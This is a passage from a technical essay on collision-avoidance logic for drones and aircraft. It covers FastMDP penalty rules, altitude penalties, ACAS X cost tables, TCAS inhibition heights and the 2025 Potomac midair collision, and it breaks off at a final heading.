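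$$-r\,\big(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\big)$$

The published sum has one more term, $\gamma^k$, which seems to be a mistake, because in the preceding lemma an aircraft one step from the edge incurs the penalty only once. The theorem is that if two regions are more than one step apart, the value of any state is the lower of the values that each region would give alone. The result extends to any number of separated regions.

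This does not justify keeping only the largest penalty. If the regions are separated, an aircraft can be inside only one of them and the others contribute zero, so the largest penalty equals the sum of the penalties. The two rules differ only where regions overlap, as when an intruder's risk well extends into a building's margin, and the theorem excludes that case. Buildings alone can also violate the theorem's condition, because two buildings less than 10 m apart have overlapping 5 m margins.

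The theorem also assumes there is no goal, and its proof relies on the aircraft having no reason to enter a penalty region. If there is a goal, the best policy might be to cut across a corner of a region to reach the reward sooner, and the value of nearby states would then depend on both the reward and the penalty. Subtracting a separately computed penalty from a separately computed goal value is therefore still an approximation, as it was in 2022.

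The pseudocode also differs from the proof. Bertram and colleagues write that they compute each building's value with the sum above, but the pseudocode shows only the single term $r_b\,\gamma^{d_b}$. In the example, the single term gives 349. The sum, if one step is one metre, gives 1,413, which would outweigh the intruder. Under the sum, the drone would ignore the building for only the first metre or so inside the margin, and after that it would ignore the intruder instead. The pseudocode looks up $r_b$ as a function of depth, so the actual program may have computed the sum in that lookup.

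### Altitude of the drone now, or after the manoeuvre?

The pseudocode computes the goal, intruder and building terms for each candidate state, $s_j$, but computes the altitude term from the drone's current state, $s_t$. Taken literally, the pseudocode gives every action the same altitude penalty, so the penalty does not favor climbing over descending when the drone is too low.

The altitude penalty is also included in the maximum, so it can mask smaller penalties. Suppose a drone is below its minimum altitude, which carries a penalty of 400. Action A takes it within 10 m of an intruder, as in the example, but with no building nearby. Action B avoids the intruder but ends 10 m further from the waypoint.

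| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altitude penalty | −247 | 120 | B |
| Altitude penalty inside the maximum | −279 | −280 | A |
| Altitude penalty subtracted separately | −647 | −280 | B |

In the middle row, the altitude penalty replaces A's intruder penalty and B's zero penalty. A and B then differ only in their goal values, so the drone flies towards the intruder to gain 10 m.

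The program that ran the simulation may well differ from the printed version. In the 2019 pseudocode for an aerial pursuit game, the altitude is that of the candidate state. The 2020 paper uses $s_t$ for both the current state and the candidates. The 2023 version renames the candidates $s_j$, and the altitude line may have kept the old symbol. The same listing also passes a building instead of a candidate state to the function that measures distance from buildings, which can't be right. However, the accompanying text also says the penalty depends on "our current altitude".

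Correcting the symbol would help a drone that can climb above the minimum altitude within the projected time, but it would not fully remove the masking. If the penalty is the same at every height below the minimum, and no action gets the drone above it in time, every candidate action still receives the same penalty of 400.

The 2020 paper avoids this problem by subtracting both the altitude penalty and the largest of the other penalties at each step of a one-second projected path. A constant altitude penalty then lowers all scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. But the paper also replaces negative scores with zero. The goal is worth at most 200, so an altitude penalty above 200 makes every action tie at zero until one of them gets the aircraft out of the penalised band.

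### The hard deck

An altitude penalty can also be so large that no reward can compete with it. Bertram and Wei (2019), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Multiple-Pursuer-Multiple-Evader Pursuit/Evasion Game*, simulated two teams of aircraft chasing each other in three dimensions. A reward of 200 draws each aircraft towards an opponent, and a reward of 10 draws it towards a teammate. The "hard deck" is a minimum altitude 500 above the highest terrain, and any aircraft that goes below it counts as crashed. The units are probably metres, which the aircraft model uses. The penalty applies in a band above the deck:

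$$h_{\text{deck}} = h_{\max} + 500, \qquad r_{\text{penalty}} = -(10{,}000 - h) \quad \text{for } h_{\text{deck}} \le h \le h_{\text{deck}} + 1{,}000$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the height of the highest terrain. If $h_{\max}$ is 500, the penalty is 8,000 at the top of the band and 9,000 at the deck. Bertram and Wei intended the penalty to override every positive reward, and it does, because the maximum reward is 200.

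The size of the penalty matters mainly at the top of the band, where it deters aircraft from entering. The faster team's top speed is Mach 0.35, about 120 m/s, so an aircraft can't change its height by more than about 120 m in the one-second projection. Deep inside the band, every option therefore carries a penalty of several thousand, and only the differences between options affect the choice. The penalty changes by 1 for each metre of height, while the pursuit reward changes by at most 0.2 for each metre of distance. A metre of climb is worth at least five times as much as a metre of pursuit, which is enough to make the aircraft pull up. Climbing doesn't always take priority over avoiding a collision, because the collision penalty changes by more than 1 per metre within about 110 m of the centre of an opponent's risk well.

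The 2019 pseudocode has a different penalty, 1,000 minus the altitude, and the 2020 paper repeats it. If the altitude is height above the deck, the penalty falls sensibly from 1,000 at the deck to zero at the top of the band. If it is height above sea level and the highest terrain is at zero, the band runs from 500 to 1,500 and the penalty is negative above 1,000. Subtracting a negative penalty gives a bonus of up to 500, which would attract aircraft to the upper part of the band they are supposed to avoid. Bertram and Wei describe aircraft pulling up in response to the penalty, so the program presumably used a formula that worked.

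The side with the performance advantage won every contest, and 97% of its aircraft survived even when each side had 100. The survival figures don't separate losses by cause, so we can't tell from them how well the hard deck prevented crashes into the ground.

A penalty of this size is safe to use only if the planner subtracts it separately, as the 2019 version does. If the 2023 maximum included a penalty of 8,000, the penalties for intruders and buildings would have no effect while the aircraft stayed in the band.

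### The New York test

For the 2023 test, Bertram and colleagues extracted floor plans from a three-dimensional model of part of New York and merged the resulting thousands of polygons into 330 convex shapes with at most 11 corners each. One hundred drones, each with a top speed of 20 m/s, took off one second apart. Their start and goal positions were chosen randomly but were the same for every planner. The test gave the drones perfect information about their surroundings, but the researchers point out that satellite navigation and the position broadcasts aircraft use today would not be precise or frequent enough for such flights.

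FastMDP was compared with three other planners, all following routes from the same network. One was ORCA, which was also in the 2022 comparison. The other two were Rapidly-exploring Random Trees (RRT), which grows a tree of possible paths by random sampling until one reaches the goal, and RRT*, a variant that periodically reconnects the branches to shorten the paths.

| Planner | Closest passes between drones | Distance from buildings |
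|---|---|---|
| FastMDP | 13 m at the closest, most often about 20 m | Most often about 10 m, and fewer close passes than the others |
| ORCA | About 1 to 2 m | Some collisions |
| RRT and RRT* | Numerous collisions | Similar to ORCA above 2 m |

The peaks at 20 m and 10 m are the distances at which FastMDP's penalties began. (The 10 m for buildings doesn't match the 5 m margin in the description of the algorithm, and the reason is unclear.) The drones flew up to the edge of the penalised region because nothing in the score rewarded staying further away. The separation they kept therefore depended mostly on the radius the designers chose. Bertram and colleagues set the radius around other drones at 20 m so that a drone would have time to react before the separation fell to zero. In the worst case, another drone came 7 m inside that radius.

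Whether a separation of 13 m is enough depends on the definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). It is far below the ACAS X limit, and if the two drones were at nearly the same height, it could count as an NMAC even under the smallest definition proposed for small drones. Two drones flying head-on at top speed close 13 m in about a third of a second.

The other planners had handicaps. ORCA could manoeuvre only horizontally and had no information about the buildings, because the researchers couldn't get its published software to handle obstacles. Its collisions with buildings are therefore unsurprising, and its close passes might have been wider if it could have climbed. But it could change velocity instantly, while FastMDP and the tree planners had turning limits. RRT and RRT* were the fairest comparison, since they flew in three dimensions and accounted for both drones and buildings.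 When they failed to find a path to the waypoint, as they often did, the drone followed the branch that came nearest to it. They were also slow. RRT took between 0.17 and 2 seconds for each decision, and a drone at top speed covers 40 m in 2 seconds.

The results are good evidence that FastMDP can fly 100 drones through a complicated set of streets without any of them hitting another, but weak evidence about how often it would fail. If the flights were independent, no collisions in 100 flights would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 in 100. The test also doesn't show whether keeping only the largest penalty is safe. Testing that would require encounters in which a drone is close to a wall and another drone at once, run under both this rule and a different one. The results cover distances from drones and buildings but not breaches of the altitude limits, so they don't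 show whether the altitude penalty works.

### The case for soft penalties

Bertram and colleagues argue that using a hard constraint to keep a drone out of walls can do harm. RRT and RRT* do not add any path that enters a building or its safety margin. In a tight spot, nearly every path that the drone could physically fly breaks this rule, so the search tree stops growing and the planner returns no path. Wide margins also close off narrow streets that a drone could have used. With soft penalties, a drone can incur a moderate penalty for flying close to a wall to avoid a more severe one for approaching another drone, and still make progress.

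Their second argument is that a drone controls only its own movements, so two drones may dodge in the same direction and end up in conflict. A rule that sets a minimum distance gives no guidance once a drone is already too close, while a penalty still distinguishes bad positions from worse ones.

Later work confirms that hard constraints can leave a controller with no allowed movement. In *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) study controllers that limit how fast the safety margin between two drones may shrink. The limit tightens as the margin approaches zero, so drones that start apart stay apart, provided the controller can always find a movement that meets every limit. Each pair of drones adds one condition, and each drone has three controls. Seven drones therefore have 21 conditions and 21 controls,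 but 100 drones have 4,950 conditions and only 300 controls. Zhong and colleagues show that conflicts between conditions become more likely as numbers grow, although having more conditions than controls doesn't automatically make the problem unsolvable. They add a further condition that steers the drones towards compatible movements, which made unsolvable cases much rarer in dense simulations. A designer can therefore reduce the problem without turning every hazard into a penalty.

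RRT is also not a very good representative of planners with hard constraints. Bertram and colleagues attribute many of its close passes to poor early branches that are hard to recover from. This weakness comes from random sampling, so a different planner with the same constraints might not have it.

The main drawback of soft penalties is that the planner always returns an answer, even when no safe one exists. *PILOT* (2026), a method for training drone planners, relaxes its obstacle constraints with slack variables, which let a solution violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty. According to the paper, any slack the solver uses reduces the clearance, so finding a solution doesn't certify that the path is free of collisions.

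Henry, Tsai and Cohen (2026) report a more extreme version of this in *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances*. They used soft penalties for a drone taking off among birds and other aircraft, because a newly detected obstacle could place the drone right at the edge of a hard constraint and make the optimisation problem unsolvable. But the penalty term stayed at exactly zero in every run, so the optimiser ignored the obstacles and produced the same trajectory even when they moved. Henry and colleagues attribute this to an incompatibility between two software packages, but have not yet confirmed it. The planner's paths still satisfied everything it was checking, so the fault was not visible in normal operation, and they found it by inspecting the cost.

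The argument from unpredictability also applies much better to drones than to buildings, because another drone may turn into the ownship's path while a building stays put. *Flying over The Uncertain Nature (FORTUNE)* (2026) forbids collisions with buildings outright but treats mid-air collisions as a risk to limit, which it estimates from the number of drones in the same place. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead divides its constraints by severity, keeping the collision constraint hard and softening only those that keep obstacles in the sensor's field of view. By contrast, *Dynamic Airspace Management for UAVs in Evolving Urban Environments* (2026) weighs penalties for collisions and for frightening people against a reward for progress, even though it calls collision avoidance and human safety its foremost priorities.

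The wall-hugging example only requires a soft margin around the building, which a drone can enter at a penalty. A planner could still remove every action that ends inside the building, provided it had a fallback for when no actions remained.

Bertram and colleagues' 2020 pre-departure planner uses the soft penalty score to generate a flight plan, simulates the whole flight, and accepts the plan only if the aircraft hits neither terrain nor any aircraft whose plan was already accepted. Otherwise, it reports an error. Rejecting a plan on the ground delays the passenger, but a drone already in the air between two buildings must choose an action even if every option fails this check.

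## The ACAS X logic table: collision cost against alert cost

FastMDP scores manoeuvres during the flight and weighs hazards against progress towards a waypoint. The developers of ACAS X instead calculate the expected cost of each advisory in each encounter state long before the flight, and store the results in a logic table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. The costs do not depend on the aircraft's destination, and mainly balance the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) against the disturbance that an advisory causes.

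### Why developers moved away from the TCAS rules

TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small enough, it issues a resolution advisory. To choose the direction, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the one that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the gentlest advisory in that direction that achieves a required separation (400 ft in an example from Katz and colleagues).

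This procedure considers only one future for each manoeuvre, so engineers added rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that change course. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) write that the resulting logic contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". They report that an attempt to correct one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others.

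The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what can happen when a pilot doesn't follow the single path that TCAS predicts. One crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but descended on a controller's instruction. The other crew were also descending, following their own TCAS advisory. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later modified TCAS for this situation.

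TCAS also interrupts many safe flights. In more than four years of US monitoring data, 51% of advisories occurred when the aircraft were 500 ft apart vertically and the pilots were keeping visual separation. To alert less often, a system must decide when an alert is worth the disturbance. ACAS X does this by assigning a cost to both alerts and NMACs.

### The state, the advisories and the pilot

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe a research version of the vertical logic. Its state has five variables:

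- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, from −1,000 to 1,000 ft in steps of 100 ft
- the ownship's vertical rate, from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min in steps of 250 ft/min
- the intruder's vertical rate, on the same scale
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, written $\tau$, from 0 to 40 seconds
- the current advisory and the pilot's progress in responding to it, with 23 possible values

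This gives 8.7 million states, and none of the variables is height above the ground. The vertical table of ACAS X uses the same kinds of variables. Some ACAS X versions for drones also have a horizontal table, which uses range, bearing, heading and speeds. It represents vertical motion only as the time until vertical separation is lost.

The first advisory can be to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The system can then strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, reverse it or end it. It can also weaken a strengthened advisory. The research version leaves out milder advisories such as "do not climb", which TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X both include.

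Every second, the intruder receives a random vertical acceleration from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 3 ft/s², about a tenth of gravity. The ownship does too, except while its pilot is following an advisory. In the simplest model, the pilot always responds five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one.

Real pilots vary more than this. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, gives the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about 16% of pilots have not responded after ten. For later advisories, the chance is one in four per second.

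The logic table also depends on what is assumed about pilots who have not yet responded to a change of advisory. One model assumes that they stop following any advisory, and a second assumes that they continue with the old one. The resulting tables differ when both aircraft are level and the pilot is following a descend advisory. There, the table built with the first model never recommends strengthening the descent, because under that model doing so carries a three-in-four chance that the pilot will stop responding. The table built with the second model recommends it in some states. Both tables use the same costs, so the difference comes from the assumption about pilots.

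### What each event costs

The first research version covers only head-on encounters. A second version adds horizontal motion, and *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, gives it a lower alert cost.

| Event | Head-on version | Version with horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 | 0.001 |
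| Strengthening | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Reversal | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |

The last row is a small reward that encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and developers later tuned the costs for ACAS X in simulation.

The score doesn't include a destination, so it accounts for efficiency only through the cost of disturbing the flight. The policy therefore doesn't accept more risk near the runway, whereas FastMDP does as it approaches a landing pad. If we ignore the small reward and any later changes, an alert cost of 0.01 means an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. At 0.001, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points.

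Taken literally, the head-on version treats 100 advisories as being as bad as one NMAC. If at most one NMAC in ten is a collision, and NMACs matter only because of collisions, then one collision is as bad as 1,000 advisories or somewhat more. That would give collisions far too little weight if an advisory were only an inconvenience, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that excessive alerts can also lead to collisions with other aircraft and make pilots less likely to comply. The alert cost is partly a fixed penalty for these dangers, which the single-intruder model leaves out. The penalty does not change with traffic density, although the danger of meeting a third aircraft is greater in dense traffic.

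The small reward for staying silent adds up over the length of an advisory. With an alert cost of 0.001, a 20-second advisory has a total cost of 0.003, two thirds of which is reward the system gives up while the advisory is active. The reward therefore favours shorter advisories that start later and end promptly.

### Working backwards from the closest approach

To fill the table, the computer uses a version of the Bellman equation that minimises cost instead of maximising reward. It has no discount factor, so an NMAC 40 seconds away has its full weight:

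$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, \min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

Here $J_k(s,a)$ is the expected total cost with $k$ seconds left if the system issues advisory $a$ now and the best advisory in every later second. $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, such as 0.01 for a first advisory. The transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ come from the models of the aircraft and the pilot.

The calculation starts at $\tau = 0$, where a state has a cost of 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically and 0 otherwise. The computer then applies the equation to every state and advisory one second earlier, and repeats this step, second by second, back to the 40-second limit.

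For the head-on version, the computation took less than a minute on one processor core. It accounts for every sequence of movements in the model without listing each one.

The table stores the cost of every available advisory, not just the best one. Real aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point, so the system has to combine values from neighbouring points, and it can average costs but not advisories such as "climb" and "descend".

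The grid also introduces errors. If the relative altitude is changing at 1,000 ft/min, it changes by about 17 ft in a second, but the grid points are 100 ft apart. The computer represents this as a one-in-six chance of moving 100 ft and a five-in-six chance of not moving, which gives the right average change but too large a spread.

The 100 ft spacing also makes the cost of an NMAC inaccurate. If the program applied the NMAC definition literally, only the grid point at zero separation has a cost of 1 at $\tau = 0$, because the next point is exactly 100 ft away and so doesn't count. Interpolating between them gives a pass at 50 ft a cost of 0.5 and a pass at 90 ft a cost of 0.1, although both are NMACs. When the final altitude is very uncertain, this roughly halves the effective cost of an NMAC. A finer grid would reduce both errors, but halving the spacing of the altitude and the two vertical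 rates would multiply the number of states by about seven.

### One decision by hand

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a worked problem for the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, uses a smaller model. An intruder approaches head-on, and the system can issue no advisory, a climb at 5 m/s or a descent at 5 m/s. A random vertical acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² occurs each second, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Passing within 50 m counts as a collision and carries a penalty of 1, while every change of advisory carries a penalty of 0.01.

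Suppose changing the advisory would leave a collision probability of 0.01 and no further changes follow. The cost of changing is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

| Collision probability without a change | Cost of not changing | Cost of changing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Change |
| 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Don't change |

In the second case, a new advisory would cut the risk by a third, but the policy doesn't issue it because the reduction is only half a percentage point and the policy requires at least one.

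The textbook model also applies its 0.01 penalty for changing an advisory when the advisory ends. Issuing an advisory and later withdrawing it therefore adds 0.02 in penalties, which favors leaving an unnecessary advisory in place. The research versions of ACAS X favor withdrawing it, because they reward each second without an alert.

### Why the best policy sometimes waits

When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the optimal policy delays its advisory, even though they are on course for an NMAC. Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012) write that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS doesn't have one.

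The reason is that the intruder may soon drift up or down, and the better direction will then be clear. In the illustrative numbers below, each drift has a probability of one half. An advisory and a reversal each cost 0.01.

| Choice now | Cost if the intruder drifts up | Cost if the intruder drifts down | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.01 advisory + 0.01 reversal + 0.02 NMAC risk | 0.01 advisory | 0.025 |
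| Wait, then choose | 0.01 advisory + 0.005 NMAC risk | 0.01 advisory + 0.005 NMAC risk | 0.015 |

Waiting avoids committing the pilot to the wrong direction, but it leaves less time to manoeuvre, so some risk remains whichever way the intruder goes. Waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk exceeds 0.015. Sometimes the intruder drifts far enough away that no advisory is needed, which makes waiting better still.

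Dynamic programming automatically accounts for the benefit of waiting, because it calculates the cost of issuing no advisory now by assuming the best advisory in each later second. A rule that alerts as soon as the NMAC probability passes a threshold does not account for this benefit. In one of Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's simulated encounters, the system issued a descend advisory when the expected cost of descending was 0.012, compared with 0.013 for waiting and 0.020 for climbing.

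The policy also doesn't alert when the modelled pilot would have no time to respond. In the simplest model, the pilot always takes five seconds to respond, so a first advisory in the last five seconds would add an alert cost without changing the outcome. The policy therefore never issues one in that period, even on a direct collision course. If the model includes some chance of a faster response, the policy does alert in those seconds.

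### Reducing horizontal motion to a time

The vertical table treats $\tau$, the time until two aircraft lose horizontal separation, as an exact number, but that time depends on how both aircraft turn and change speed. A table with all the horizontal variables would need more than a terabyte of storage.

The second research version uses two smaller tables instead. One gives the vertical costs for each value of $\tau$. The other gives the probability of each value, based on the horizontal range, relative speed and direction of motion. In flight, the system averages the vertical costs, weighted by these probabilities. The two tables together need about 500 MB. Researchers have since tried to shrink such tables further with neural networks.

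This method assumes that advisories don't affect horizontal motion, which is wrong if a pilot responds by turning as well as climbing. It also averages vertical costs that each treat the arrival time as known. Each cost therefore assumes that later advisories will be timed correctly, so the average is likely to be too low.

The calculation can also stop too early, because it ends when the aircraft first come within 500 ft horizontally. In a head-on encounter, they are that close for about a second, but aircraft on nearly parallel tracks can stay that close for much longer. They may be safely separated vertically at first and then have an NMAC several seconds later. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos reduce this problem by extending the calculation for five more steps after horizontal separation is lost.

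### Looking up an advisory with uncertain sensors

Sensors don't give an exact state, so the tracking software supplies a set of possible states with a probability $b(s)$ for each. ACAS X averages the table costs over these states and issues the advisory with the lowest average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, J(s,a)$$

This method is called QMDP. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft are in a safe state, where silence has a cost of 0.002 and descending has a cost of 0.011, and a 40% chance that they are in a dangerous state, where the costs are 0.05 and 0.015. A system that considered only the most likely state would stay silent. Weighted by probability, the average cost is 0.021 for silence and 0.013 for descending, so QMDP issues the descend advisory.

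QMDP accounts for current uncertainty but assumes that it will disappear after the next decision. It therefore gives no value to actions that improve the sensor data, and it performs poorly on problems where gathering information is important. It should also make waiting look slightly better than it is, because the table assumes that the system will have the exact state a second later and can then choose the right direction.

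The same average can cover uncertainty about whether the pilot is complying with an advisory. After an advisory, the system compares the ownship's vertical rate with the pilot model and updates the probability of compliance. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that these updates may become unstable if real pilots behave in ways the model does not account for.

### Several intruders

A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may create another, as *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) points out. A second intruder would add at least two state variables to the table and make it at least a hundred times larger. ACAS X therefore uses the single-intruder table several times and combines the results.

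For each action, the system looks up the expected cost against each intruder separately and keeps the highest. It then selects the action for which that cost is lowest. Katz and colleagues call this a max-min strategy because minimising the highest cost is equivalent to maximising the lowest value.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compare this rule with adding the costs for each intruder, which counts the alert cost of the same advisory once per intruder. They also describe a third rule, which adds the collision costs but counts the alert cost only once. In the example below, the alert cost is 0.01, and the other numbers are NMAC risks chosen for illustration.

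| Action | NMAC risk, intruder A | NMAC risk, intruder B | Worst cost | Sum of costs | Sum of risks, one alert cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.020 | 0.020 | **0.030** | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Descend | 0.025 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.045 | **0.035** |
| No advisory | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | **0.040** | 0.040 |

Each rule chooses a different action. The max-min rule selects the climb because it ignores the smaller threat in each row, even though the climb's combined NMAC risk is 60% higher than the descent's. FastMDP's largest-penalty rule has the same weakness. Adding all the costs counts the alert cost twice, which results in no advisory.

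Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the first two rules on 500,000 simulated encounters with two intruders. With perfect sensors and no reward for silence, NMACs occurred in 0.085% of encounters under the max-min rule and 0.106% under addition. This is evidence that the max-min rule is safer, though it issued advisories in 62% of encounters, compared with 56% for addition. They report no results for the third rule, which seems the most sensible of the three when both threats are serious.

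All three rules also assume that, after the next second, the ownship can respond to each intruder as if the other were absent. If one intruder is above and the other below, the rules may calculate the cost of waiting as if the ownship could later descend to avoid the first and climb to avoid the second, even though it can't do both at once.

### Costs added during the flight

Some requirements are hard to include in the table, so ACAS X adds further costs during the lookup. These online costs can discourage descend advisories at low altitude, for example, or favour manoeuvres that suit a particular type of aircraft.

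They also keep two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second aircraft then adds a large cost to every advisory that conflicts with the message. In Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's simulations with realistic sensor noise, requiring compatible advisories reduced NMACs from about 30 to about 7 per million encounters.

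A large enough online cost works much like a hard constraint. Expected costs in the table are rarely much above 1, so adding 10 to an advisory's cost rules it out as long as some other action avoids the extra cost. If every available action receives the same extra cost, it cancels out and the system follows the table's ranking.

However, the developers computed the table without these costs. Its cost for waiting may be based on a descent still being possible in five seconds, even if an online cost is about to rule it out. Waiting is then more dangerous than the table indicates, and the system may delay a climb that it should have recommended at once. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note a similar inaccuracy with coordination, where the expected costs don't account for messages from other aircraft that could restrict later advisories.

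Including the restriction in the model before computing the table would solve this. For terrain, the same report suggests adding height above the ground as a state variable, with a large penalty for descend advisories at low altitude. The policy could then advise an early climb because it would account for losing the option to descend, but the table would be much larger.

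## Avoidance advice near the ground and the 2025 Washington collision

For airliners, adding height above the ground to the table is still a proposal. TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X instead stop giving some or all of their advice below set heights. They read the height from a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to whatever is directly beneath the aircraft. These limits help keep an aircraft from following an advisory into the ground, but leave it with less protection from traffic during take-off and landing. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., at a height where the jet's TCAS gives no advice to manoeuvre.

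### What TCAS suppresses, and why

TCAS II, the version on airliners, has two levels of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) announces "Traffic, traffic" and prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory (RA) tells them how to manoeuvre. As the aircraft descends, TCAS withdraws these alerts in stages.

| Alert | Suppressed below, when descending | Suppressed below, when climbing | Main reason |
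|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase descent" RA | 1,450 ft | 1,650 ft | Danger of hitting the ground |
| "Descend" RA | 1,000 ft | 1,200 ft | Danger of hitting the ground |
| All RAs | 900 ft | 1,100 ft | Unnecessary alerts |
| Spoken part of a TA | 400 ft | 600 ft | Distraction near the runway |

The 200 ft gap between the columns prevents an alert from switching on and off repeatedly when an aircraft flies near a limit. The first two limits leave similar amounts of time before an aircraft would reach the ground. It would take 35 seconds descending at 2,500 ft/min from 1,450 ft, and 40 seconds descending at 1,500 ft/min from 1,000 ft.

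The limit on all RAs has a different origin. Early versions of TCAS gave landing aircraft RAs against aircraft waiting on the ground to depart, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts could be filtered out, but nobody lowered the limits.

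Airliners also have a separate terrain-warning system, whose warnings take priority over TCAS. While a terrain warning is active, TCAS issues no RAs and mutes its voice alerts, however likely a collision with the intruder is. This ranks the hazards instead of adding them together. The ranking also covers rising ground ahead, which a radar altimeter can't detect. The height limits alone would let TCAS recommend a descent at 1,500 ft above a valley floor even if the ground rises steeply a mile further on.

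### An inhibition height as a penalty

ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, has the same limits for resolution advisories as TCAS II. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X uses online costs to suppress descend advisories at low altitude.

In the earlier research, the penalty was 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an advisory. On that scale, suppressing all RAs has the same effect as raising the penalty for every advisory from 0.01 to more than 1 while leaving silence unpenalized. An advisory can lower the chance of an NMAC by at most 100 percentage points, so silence always has the lower expected penalty, even on a certain collision course. A descending aircraft can get an RA for a modest risk at 901 ft but can't get one at 899 ft, however high the risk.

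Suppressing only descend advisories is much less drastic than suppressing all RAs, because the system can still recommend a climb. A climb takes the aircraft away from the ground, so the danger of hitting terrain doesn't justify suppressing climb advisories. The limit on all RAs therefore has to be justified by the harm of unnecessary alerts.

A sudden cut-off also creates a problem for an advisory that is already active. In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) showed 12 airline and business-jet pilots storyboards of ACAS Xa encounters. In one, a jet on approach receives a climb advisory at 950 ft, which ends when the jet reaches the 900 ft limit. A jet descending at 760 ft/min, the rate in another storyboard, loses those 50 ft in about four seconds. Simulations usually assume that pilots take five seconds to respond, so the advisory could disappear before the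 pilot had acted on it. The pilots in the study worried that a crew would think the danger had passed when the advisory disappeared, and recommended letting an active advisory continue below the limit.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet, was approaching runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with the callsign PAT25 was flying south along the Potomac on a published helicopter route. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board.

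The final half-minute, as the NTSB reconstructed it, went as follows.

| Seconds before collision | Jet's height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 ft | An automated voice in the jet makes a routine height callout |
| 26 | – | The control tower's conflict alert activates |
| 19 | 448 ft | The jet's TCAS announces "Traffic. Traffic." |
| 17 | – | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a microphone press in the helicopter blocks most of the instruction |
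| 6 | 341 ft | The jet levels its wings on final approach, with the helicopter at 266 ft |
| 1 | 313 ft | The jet's controls move sharply nose-up |

The TA came when the aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. The spoken alert did not include the helicopter's position, and there would have been no spoken alert if the jet had been 50 ft lower. TCAS issued no RA because the jet was already at about half the height below which it stops issuing them.

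This removed the only alert that would have told the crew to manoeuvre. PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a TA alone, but to follow an RA promptly even if it contradicted the controller. Homendy (2026) says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the crew would probably have followed an RA if they had received one, and that this might have prevented the collision. The NTSB concluded that TCAS "operated as designed" but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and inhibition heights.

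The NTSB's probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and also cites heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It lists the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems, such as the inhibition heights, only as a contributing factor. The route had a ceiling of 200 ft, and the helicopter was at about 278 ft when it hit the jet. But even a helicopter at 200 ft over the eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 ft of vertical separation from a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33. This is less than the 100 ft vertical limit in the definition of an NMAC, so an NMAC could occur even if both crews followed their charts.

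### Running the encounter again

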